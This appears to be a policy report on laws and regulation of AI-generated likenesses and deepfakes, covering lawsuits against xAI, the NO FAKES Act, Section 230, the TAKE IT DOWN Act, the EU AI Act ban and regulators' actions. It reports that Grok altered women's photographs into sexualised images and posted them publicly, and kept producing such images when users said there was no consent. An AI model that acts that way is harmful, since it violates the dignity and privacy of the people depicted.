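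## Who controls a likeness in law, and can a vendor be sued over one?

On 2 January 2026, a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and had posted the result publicly, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). Three weeks later she sued xAI as Jane Doe in a federal court in California.

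Doe made about ten claims. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists defective design and manufacture, negligence, public nuisance, unfair competition, two kinds of misuse of her likeness, defamation, infliction of emotional distress and intrusion into private affairs. Lawyers often plead everything they can, but Doe also had no single obvious claim. American law gives people several narrower rights instead of a general right to control pictures of themselves. Courts developed those rights with advertisers, newspapers and prying neighbours in mind, and Doe's case fits each only partly.

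### A right for people who can sell their faces

The right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity, comes from state law. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that most but not all states have some version of it. In California, someone suing under judge-made law has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained an advantage by doing so and caused them harm. California also has a statute against knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. It guarantees a winning plaintiff at least $750, even if they can't prove a loss.

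States disagree about whether the right to control a likeness survives death, partly because they have different ideas of what the right is for. A right that protects privacy can reasonably end at death, but a property right can pass to heirs, who in California can enforce it for 70 years after the person dies. When OpenAI let estates opt out of Sora, it may therefore have given some families a power they didn't have in law.

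The right of publicity works well for an actor, who can show what an advertiser would have paid, but badly for a nurse whose colleague makes a humiliating picture of her, because the colleague isn't selling anything and she has lost no fee. Even if she could use the California statute, $750 would not pay for a lawyer. The losing side also has to pay the winner's legal fees, so a private person with an uncertain case could end up owing far more than she could have won.

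Doe has to show that xAI, not just the user who requested the picture, gained from using her likeness. She could point out that Grok posted it on a network that earns money from attention. xAI could answer that it had no interest in her in particular, since the feature would have worked just as well with anyone's photograph. That answer seems strong against the statutory claim, which concerns products and advertising, but weaker against the judge-made claim, which doesn't require the advantage to be commercial.

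### Defamation, privacy and data protection

The other possible claims don't depend on commercial use, but they have gaps of their own.

| Claim | What the person has to show | Difficulty with a generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that damaged their reputation | Viewers who know the picture is fake may not believe anything false |
| False light (not in every state) | A misleading and highly offensive portrayal that reached the public | The same difficulty, and a picture sent to one person isn't public |
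| Intrusion | Someone pried into their private affairs | The original photograph was often public |
| Infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct that caused severe distress | The user's conduct may be outrageous, but the vendor's is harder to judge |
| Data protection (mainly outside the US) | A company used their personal information without a valid legal basis | Much of the enforcement depends on regulators |

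Famous people face an extra obstacle in American defamation law, because they have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A user who makes a fake picture of a senator usually knows it is false, but the vendor's software produces it in seconds, perhaps without any employee seeing it. Her case against the vendor would be stronger if she had complained and the product had gone on making similar pictures.

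Data-protection law fits private people best. It treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal information, regardless of whether the person is famous or anyone believes the altered version. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated Grok on this basis. But a regulator's order to a company doesn't necessarily bring the person in the picture any money, and the United States has no general federal law of this kind.

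### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill amended in June, would give everyone in the country the same right to control "digital replicas" of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person doing something they didn't do. The definition would cover a convincing fake photograph of a senator at a protest she never attended, but not a cartoon of her.

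The right would be property, but living people could only license it, not sell it. Each license could last up to ten years and would require a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Sora's setting that opened a cameo to everyone might not have met that standard, since it let strangers choose the uses.

The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs who could show recent authorised use could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. This would settle how long an estate keeps control, which OpenAI left open when it let estates opt out. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his estate could hold the right until 2038 at the latest, while nobody could hold the right to Napoleon's likeness.

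The bill would mainly help private people by removing the need to show that their face is worth money. Someone who knowingly shared a replica without permission would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and a court would normally make them pay the winner's legal fees. Parents could sue on behalf of their children. Labelling a picture as AI-generated would not be a defence, so a vendor's watermarks and metadata would not protect a user who shared it.

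The bill is much more lenient toward vendors. It would make them liable for products that are primarily designed to replicate specifically identified people without permission, that have little other commercial purpose, or that are marketed for that use. Supplying any other product would not by itself make a vendor liable for replicas that users share. Vendor liability would probably extend to a LoRA of one actress on a model-sharing site, but not to ChatGPT or Gemini.

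OpenAI and Google could therefore keep letting users generate politicians by name, and the bill would not force vendors to adopt a common opt-in rule. A vendor could still use looser rules to attract users, who would bear most of the legal risk.

Grok is a harder case because its own account posted the altered pictures on X. Under the text, a court could decide either that xAI had shared the replicas or that they were material users had directed Grok to post. In the second case, X would have to act only after a formal notice or court order.

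The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. He asked whether the bill could apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. The bill had not become law by the start of October.

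The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary, news and most documentary uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit, so The Onion would have a defence. But that defence might come too late for a joke about a debate or an election. To keep its own protection from lawsuits, a platform that received a valid notice would have to take the picture down as soon as feasible. The person who posted it could object, but only with a notarised signature and under penalty of perjury. The platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the picture, and could decide not to restore it.

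In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. The first criticism fairly describes the notice system. The second is less persuasive, because private people would gain a claim they mostly lack today. The bill also penalizes abusive notices. A complainant who didn't consider in good faith whether the satire exemption applied would owe at least $25,000, though the satirist would have to sue to collect it.

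*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, says the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas. The bill's text preserves claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and under later state statutes on sexual or election-related replicas. An actor in California could therefore use both the state's right of publicity and the new federal right.

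### Free speech and transformative use

The First Amendment limits what governments can punish, including through damages awarded by a court, but it doesn't require a company to make a picture a user asks for. If ChatGPT refuses a comedian's request, the comedian has no free-speech claim against OpenAI, but OpenAI can raise a free-speech defense if a politician sues it.

False pictures have some protection too. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains that the Supreme Court held in 2012, in *United States v. Alvarez*, that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. The legal scholar Marc Blitz argued in 2020 that this decision presumptively protects deepfake videos, although he thought governments could regulate some. Courts have long allowed restrictions on obscenity, defamation and fraud. A forged picture of a senator might be protected as commentary, but an investment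 scam that used her face would not be.

In right-of-publicity cases, California courts also ask whether the defendant transformed the likeness into something new. The state's Supreme Court set out this test in 2001, in a case about T-shirts printed with a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The artist lost because the drawing was a skilful but conventional portrait, so its value came mainly from the comedians' fame. Two years later the same court ruled for the publisher of a comic book that turned two real musicians into half-human, half-worm villains.

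Under this test, a generator's most realistic pictures are the hardest to defend. A photorealistic portrait of an actor resembles the T-shirt, while a surreal cartoon of him resembles the comic. OpenAI's current policy makes a similar distinction by requiring consent when a likeness could pass for real.

Vendors might argue that their users transform the likeness. A federal appeals court rejected a related argument in 2013, when a former college quarterback, Ryan Hart, sued the video game maker Electronic Arts over a realistic copy of him. Players could change the copy's appearance, but the court held that this was not enough to make the game's use of his likeness transformative. Electronic Arts had deliberately put Hart in the game, whereas the maker of a general image model usually hasn't singled anyone out, so the ruling helps plaintiffs but doesn't decide their cases.

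### Does Section 230 cover a picture the vendor's own model made?

Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. If a user uploads a defamatory photograph to X, the person in it can sue the user but generally not X. The protection doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material.

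A vendor can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that the generator was a neutral tool. The reply is that Doe's photograph was harmless, and that xAI's model created the harmful part, the bikini and the exposed body beneath it. This reply seems stronger to me, because the user contributed only a few words to that part.

The case law supports both sides in part. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, was not protected for making users answer questions about traits such as sex and sexual orientation, because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. The site kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. A prompt box resembles that blank box, but Roommates.com only displayed what users typed, while an image generator makes something new from it.

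Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the vendor's own conduct. Doe's defective design claims do this by targeting how xAI built Grok rather than what X published. But product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts don't agree on how far it applies to software.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether it includes a state's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal law. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that it includes state publicity rights, in a case brought by a Philadelphia newsreader whose photograph had appeared in online dating advertisements. A Section 230 defence that would fail in Philadelphia might therefore succeed in San Francisco. The NO FAKES Act would remove this difference for claims brought under it, because it classifies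 the right it creates as intellectual property.

### The terms that users agree to

xAI has relied heavily on its contracts with users. Users' guarantee that they have permission for the likenesses they supply may allow the company to recover money from someone who lied. But that promise is between the user and the company. It can't cancel the rights of the person in the picture, who wasn't part of the agreement.

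The contracts also affect where people can sue. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, which does not include the company's headquarters, according to KQED. xAI used this clause to try to move Doe's case there. By then three other people had joined her, including a man from New Jersey and a woman whose father had allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. The complaint doesn't describe this woman as an X user, so it is hard to see why X's terms should bind her.

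In July 2026, the court let the plaintiffs in the deepfake suit against xAI stay anonymous because it found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026) in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Around late September, the judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable for the pictures.

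xAI's terms had already failed it in a separate privacy lawsuit. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of them. If other courts agree, xAI may also struggle to enforce the clauses that put responsibility on users, at least against people who signed up through the same screens.

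Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleged that Grok had altered a photograph of her at 14 to put her in a bikini and had made sexualised images of her as an adult, Newsday reported. Her lawyers' announcement, C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), said the case moved to federal court almost immediately. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York. In April she asked the Texas court to dismiss that suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

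A dispute over where a case is heard can matter as much as a legal argument, because many people depicted in fake pictures can't afford to sue at all, let alone fight in two courts for months as a company can. Although St. Clair is well known and has specialist lawyers, the two sides were still arguing in April over which court should hear the case.

### xAI sues its users

In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It was understood to be the first lawsuit by an AI company against a user over what its own system had made (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI sought damages, accusing him of breaking its terms and writing prompts designed to defeat Grok's safeguards. The company also faces a claim in London's High Court that tests whether a developer is responsible for what its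 users make.

In August xAI sued an Arkansas photographer, accusing him of using pictures of his young clients to make sexual images with Grok. The company argues that he bears full legal responsibility, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), which mentions no ruling.

If the accusations are true, both men deserve to be held responsible. But xAI could be liable too, because several defendants can be liable for the same harm. A court could find both that the photographer betrayed his clients and that xAI failed to build adequate filters. xAI's lawsuits also let it argue publicly that determined offenders defeated its safeguards. That might be true of these two users, but it doesn't explain the public bikini pictures of January well.

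Other plaintiffs are trying to hold companies further from the user responsible. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI over sexual images of children, added Stability AI as a defendant. The firm alleges that Stability AI released open-weight models without adequate safeguards and that outsiders built "nudify" apps on them. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reuses abusive images as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. None of these allegations has been proven. The claim against Stability AI could matter most for the market, because an open-weight vendor can't fix a released model and has no contract with many of the people who use it.

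### An advertisement the actor never made

Suppose a vitamin company uses a generator to make a realistic photograph of a famous living actor holding its bottle, then runs five versions as advertisements on a social network. The actor normally charges $200,000 for an endorsement.

His claim against the seller is about as strong as a right-of-publicity claim can be. The seller used his face to sell pills without his consent, and he lost a fee. The seller can't plausibly call the pictures satire, and they aren't transformative, because they are valuable only for looking like him. He could also sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law. A defamation claim would add little unless being associated with the pills would damage his reputation.

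Under the NO FAKES Act, the seller would owe the larger of two amounts: $25,000 per work, which would total $125,000 if a court counted the five versions separately, or the actor's actual losses plus the seller's profits, which would be at least $200,000. The bill would therefore change little for the actor in a state that already protects him well. If the seller had used a local dentist's face, her lost fee might be close to zero, and the $125,000 would be far more than the $750 that California guarantees.

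The actor's claim against the vendor is much weaker. The vendor didn't run the advertisements and may have earned just a monthly subscription fee from the seller. It would cite its terms of service, which probably prohibit such deception, and it might raise Section 230 as a defense. The NO FAKES Act would also protect the vendor, unless it had designed or marketed the generator for copying particular people.

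His case could be stronger if he had already sent the vendor an opt-out form. The vendor could then hardly deny knowing that he objected, and a failed filter would look more like negligence. A vendor that offers such a form therefore creates evidence against itself, but that is a poor reason not to offer one. His case could also be stronger if the vendor had used his face in its own advertisements to show how realistic its pictures were. The vendor would then be in the same position as the pill seller, and neither its terms nor Section 230 would protect it.

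## What do deepfake laws and regulators demand of vendors?

The actor in the vitamin advertisement would have to find the pictures, hire a lawyer and pay for a lawsuit. Some laws written for deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people) let prosecutors and regulators act instead. These laws can apply to the person who makes or shares a deepfake, the platform that hosts it, or the vendor that makes the generator. Most apply to users and platforms, and the strictest ones cover sexual images. The laws leave vendors largely free to decide whether users may depict a senator at a protest.

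| Law | Person who makes or shares a picture | Platform that hosts it | Maker of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | May not publish intimate images without consent | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty, unless it also publishes or hosts the pictures |
| EU Digital Services Act | No duty | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks | A duty only if the generator is part of such a platform |
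| UK Online Safety Act | May not share intimate images without consent | Must protect users from illegal content | A duty mainly if it also runs a platform |
| EU AI Act, ban on intimate deepfakes | Professional users may not make them | No separate duty | May not offer a system that makes them, or that lacks adequate safeguards |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | No separate duty | Must mark what the system produces |

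### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, became law on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are "authentic or synthetic" (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

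The TAKE IT DOWN Act's rules for platforms took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. They cover websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-posted material, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). These platforms must let people report an intimate image and must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove identical copies, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*.

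A company that only makes a generator has no duty under either part. ChatGPT gives a picture to the user in private, so it probably isn't a forum, and the user commits the crime only by publishing the picture. X is clearly a forum. OpenAI's Sora app, which had a feed of users' videos, would probably have been one too, but it closed about three weeks before the duty began.

The 48-hour rule helps most when the victim already knows about the picture. The women whose photographs Grok altered in public threads could see the results, but a woman whose colleague shares a fake nude in a private chat may never learn about it. The rule also applies to one picture at a time. An attacker can generate a slightly different version in seconds, and the platform may not have to remove it until it receives another request.

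The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The civil penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. The agency began by opening a website for complaints about platforms that don't respond (FTC, 2026) and sending warning letters.

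Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, is also aimed mainly at users. It would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or solicits sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House of Representatives had not yet voted on it.

### The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes

The European Union has gone further and regulated the generator itself through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changes to the Act that didn't include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The timing suggests that Grok prompted the ban, though the ban doesn't name Grok.

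AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, supported the ban, arguing in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that existing laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly dealt with how platforms spread these images. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thought lawmakers had rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that particular use. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

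A vendor can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system whose purpose is to make such pictures, like an app that "undresses" people in photographs. The other is to offer a general-purpose generator, like Gemini or Grok, without reasonable and adequate safeguards when its design or abilities make such pictures a foreseeable and reproducible result. So a one-off failure shouldn't count, and neither should a result that depends on "significant technical modification".

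The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering finished pictures. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A vendor that develops a better filter could therefore raise the legal standard for its rivals. Vendors must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report.

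The definitions exclude a lot, as some examples show. Suppose that in each case the person in the picture is real and hasn't consented.

| Picture | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude made from a clothed photograph | Yes |
| Realistic edit into a bikini, with intimate parts covered | No |
| Cartoonish nude of a politician | No |
| Existing intimate photograph with a new background | No |
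| Existing intimate photograph altered to expose more | Yes |
| Realistic picture of a clothed senator at a protest | No |

The ban's preamble leaves out realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, though the ban still covers exposed buttocks. It would therefore not cover many of the pictures that Grok posted in January 2026, even though they probably helped bring it about. X's rule of 14 January is stricter on this point, because it stopped the Grok account from putting real people into bikinis and underwear.

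The preamble sets something close to an opt-in rule for systems meant to make sexual pictures of real people. The vendor needs a way to reliably collect the depicted person's consent and prove that the person gave it. A recording like the one Sora asked for might meet that standard, but a box ticked by the user probably wouldn't. AlgorithmWatch had listed a mandatory consent request for depicting any real person, which would also have affected ordinary portraits and satire.

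The ban doesn't cover most private users. It applies to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore doesn't break the AI Act, though he may well break his country's criminal law. The app's vendor could be liable under the Act if its safeguards were poor.

The ban's effect on open-weight models is less clear. The preamble, which mentions open-source releases, says corrective measures should be reasonable given how the vendor released the system. That seems to allow for copies already on people's computers, which a maker can't fix. But the law doesn't make clear whether adding a small file such as a LoRA counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the maker of the original model could escape responsibility for many of the fakes described earlier. Someone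 who packages the model and the add-on as an undressing app would have a much weaker defence, because the app's purpose would be obvious.

### The first days of the ban

Companies that break the EU's ban on AI "nudification" face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, and the tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. In research for Green members of the European Parliament, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted more than 38 million visits to the ten sites in October, over six million of them from the EU.

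The research covered only one afternoon, which is too short to judge the law, and its sponsors were campaigning for enforcement. Still, the sites had more than four months' notice, since the EU published the regulation on 24 July. The Commission's first reported step was to send Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. It presumably chose them because people find these tools through their app stores, search results and advertisements. Regulators can also find those companies more easily than the owner of an undressing site, who may be anonymous and far away.

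### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has also banned undressing technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about free speech and technology at Techdirt, called the law "ridiculously overbroad", though he thought Grok and similar tools deserved to be shunned. His support for xAI's argument carries some weight because he plainly dislikes the company, but he has long criticized laws that restrict speech online, so his objection isn't surprising.

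European lawmakers expected a similar objection. They acknowledged in the preamble that their ban interferes with free expression, but defended it as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. American courts usually protect speech more strongly than European ones, so even a closely tailored ban could fail in the United States.

### Labels for generated pictures

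The AI Act's other main rule on deepfakes requires disclosure. Vendors must mark what their generators produce in a form that software can detect, and professional users must tell viewers when content is a deepfake, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that vendors whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

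The headline of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* gives the possible penalty as 3% of turnover. Vendors can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the rules apply whether or not they sign it.

The labelling duty changes little for OpenAI and Google, which already added invisible marks to their pictures. A vendor could let users generate pictures of any politician in Europe and still comply with the duty, and it might even cite the marks to justify looser rules.

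### Britain, China, South Korea and India

Britain first targeted the people who share and make intimate images. The Online Safety Act made it a crime to share them without consent, including fake ones, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create them or ask someone else to. Valverde (2026), in *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown*, reports that in January 2026 the government was also advancing a bill to make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed for making them. Like the EU's rule on systems built to undress people, this offence would be hard to use against a general chatbot because it would cover only tools "designed" for the purpose.

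Ofcom, the media regulator, enforces the platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in extreme cases, ask a court to block British access to a site. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that their deadline for limiting the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, was weeks away.

China regulated face editing earlier than most countries. Its "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, require services that let users edit faces or voices to prompt those users to inform the person concerned and get their consent. The rule is formally opt-in, but the vendor still relies largely on the user to get consent, as OpenAI did when it let Sora users attest that the people depicted had agreed. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

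In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels. Rules India introduced in February 2026 require labels on synthetic content and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after a court or government order.

### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest in January 2026 by blocking Grok altogether. A block also removes a product's harmless uses, but the company loses users immediately, and the government doesn't first have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. The Associated Press reported in *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) that France and India had issued warnings and that Brazil had called for an investigation.

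California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January, the day X announced its limits on Grok's edits. He said Grok's editing functions were helping people produce intimate deepfakes on a large scale to harass women and girls. Other states have since sued, including Virginia and Oregon in November. Canada's privacy commissioner published findings against X and xAI in June.

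Ofcom also opened its investigation of X in January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X broke the law. Ofcom had found that some users could still access pornography on X without verifying their age, and X then changed its systems to prevent this. Ofcom (2026) published this update alongside a report on how X handles hate and terror content. Ofcom will now focus on illegal content and X's handling of complaints.

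Ofcom's investigation apparently led X to change its age checks before any ruling. The evidence is worse for the rule on undressing people. The News International also cited findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them hadn't consented. A filter that worked as X described should have refused those requests most easily, because the users had stated that there was no consent.

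The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. The European Commission was investigating Grok but, according to her, had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

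Her argument is persuasive for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, because the pictures appeared on the platform itself. It is harder to extend to Grok's separate website, where a user can make a picture without visiting X. The omission also matters for the new EU ban. Under its preamble, the assessment of an AI system built into a very large platform starts from the platform's own risk report, but all three of X's reports lacked that starting point for Grok.

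The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but not over Grok. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), the fine was for X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. That investigation took two years, so the Grok case, still open after less than one year, isn't unusually slow. In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled. Vergnolle worries that American pressure could weaken enforcement more generally.

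French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. If they proved this, they would show a commercial motive more directly than the Commission has to, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to manage risks whatever their motives.

X announced its main restriction on 14 January, long before Ofcom or the Commission could reach a decision. Government pressure may still have caused it, because two countries had just blocked Grok and others had issued warnings or opened investigations. But users, journalists and advocacy groups were also complaining, and the company didn't say which pressure mattered most.

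### How a law becomes a product rule

When a country bans something a generator can do, the vendor can change its rule for all users or geoblock the feature in that country. X did both in January, limiting Grok's edits for all users and geoblocking similar images where they were illegal. The Associated Press began its report by saying the limit on edits applied only where such edits were illegal, although the company's statement said it applied to all users. Confusing the two rules could also make a local change look global.

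A vendor that geoblocks keeps its general rule and makes an exception where the law requires one, so its tool refuses a user in Leeds a picture that it makes for a user in Dallas. This makes commercial sense because it complies with the law and disappoints the fewest customers. The vendor may also object on principle to letting the strictest government in the world decide what everyone else can make.

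Geoblocking works reasonably well when a country objects to what its own residents see or do. It works less well for sexual deepfakes, because the block depends on the user's location and the person who needs protection is the one in the picture. A British geoblock won't stop a man in Dallas from making a fake nude of a woman in Leeds and sending it to her colleagues. Valverde adds that users can disguise their location, so a geoblock isn't fully reliable even inside the country.

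The EU's AI Act applies to any vendor that offers a system in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also covers foreign vendors when people use their systems' output in the EU, so blocking European users might not protect a vendor whose fakes circulate there. Regulators would still have to prove where a picture came from and collect a fine from a company that may have no office in Europe. EDRi complains that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home.

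British law gives even more weight to a geoblock. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while the service is breaking its duties (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). A site that blocks British users is no longer in breach, so Ofcom can't seek an order, even though the site could easily become available again. Ofcom also can't get an order just because such a site hasn't paid its fine.

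Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for orders in advance and also use them against companies that don't pay fines. The second change would address a practical problem, because Ofcom has trouble collecting money from overseas sites with no British assets. His proposals would make it harder for a site to return to Britain, but they wouldn't change what it offers elsewhere.

Whether a law changes a generator worldwide may therefore depend on which safeguard the vendor uses to comply. A model trained to refuse carries that training everywhere it is offered, unless the vendor pays to train and maintain a second version. A filter on finished pictures is much easier to turn on in France and off in the United States. The EU's list of possible safeguards includes both kinds, and a vendor that wants to keep its looser rule elsewhere has an obvious reason to prefer the filter.

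## Does one vendor's relaxation push the others to follow?

Most of these laws leave vendors free to decide whether users may depict politicians and actors, so competition could easily affect that decision. A forum user predicted in 2022 that competitors would undercut the "responsible AI" movement, and some later changes fit the prediction. OpenAI and Google used to refuse requests to depict named politicians, and now accept many of them. But xAI, Meta and Civitai have each withdrawn something they once allowed.

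### Three possible explanations

One possibility is direct pressure, in which a looser vendor attracts users and its rivals relax their own rules to win them back. If so, rivals should relax their rules on the same feature fairly soon after the first vendor does, and vendors should rarely tighten their rules while a looser rival is growing.

Vendors may instead relax their rules because of changes that affect all of them at about the same time, such as filters improving, users getting tired of refusals, or politicians attacking companies for censorship. In that case, relaxations should cluster in time even if no vendor leads, and vendors should also loosen their rules on other subjects in the same period.

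Incidents and laws could also explain the changes. If so, vendors would tighten their rules after a scandal, lawsuit or new law and relax them once attention fades. The new restrictions would likely come within days or weeks of an incident and address the particular harm in the news.

These explanations can overlap. A better filter makes a scandal less likely, so copying a looser rival becomes less risky. A vendor can therefore honestly cite its filters as a reason for relaxing its rules, even if it wanted to relax them because a rival had succeeded.

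### An illustration with two vendors

Suppose, using invented figures, that two vendors sell similar generators and each earns 10 when both refuse to depict real people. If only one allows it, that vendor gains 4 and the other loses 4. Any vendor that allows it also bears an incident cost from things like lawsuits, lost advertisers and bad publicity.

| What the vendors do | Incident cost of 2 | Incident cost of 5 | Cost of 5 alone, 2 if both relax |
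|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay strict | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one relaxes | Permissive 12, strict 6 | Permissive 9, strict 6 | Permissive 9, strict 6 |
| Both relax | 8 each | 5 each | 8 each |

With a cost of 2, a vendor earns more by relaxing its rules, whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival is strict, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival is permissive. Both vendors therefore relax and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict.

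When the incident cost is 5, a vendor that relaxes earns 9 instead of 10 against a strict rival and 5 instead of 6 against a permissive one, so both vendors stay strict. In either case, relaxing gains or saves the vendor 4 before the incident cost, so it relaxes when that cost is below 4.

The cost of relaxing may also depend on what the rival does. A vendor that relaxes alone gets all the bad publicity, while one that follows can argue that the practice is normal. If relaxing costs a vendor 5 when it does so alone but 2 when both do, two strict vendors stay strict, because relaxing first would earn 9 instead of 10, and two permissive vendors stay permissive, because going back alone would earn 6 instead of 8. But if one strict vendor relaxes anyway, because it underestimates the cost or wants growth more than profit, its rival falls to 6 and can get back to 8 only by following.

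The cost could also rise when both relax, for example if lawmakers ignore one loose vendor but act when the practice spreads. If the cost is 2 for relaxing alone and 5 when both relax, one vendor relaxes and earns 12. The market stays divided because the other vendor earns 6 by staying strict and would earn only 5 by following.

The illustration assumes that both vendors want the same customers. A company that sells pictures to advertisers, such as Adobe, may gain from being the only strict vendor. The calculation also leaves out the people in the pictures, so harm to them affects the outcome only if it becomes a cost for a vendor.

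### Eighteen moves from 2022 to 2026

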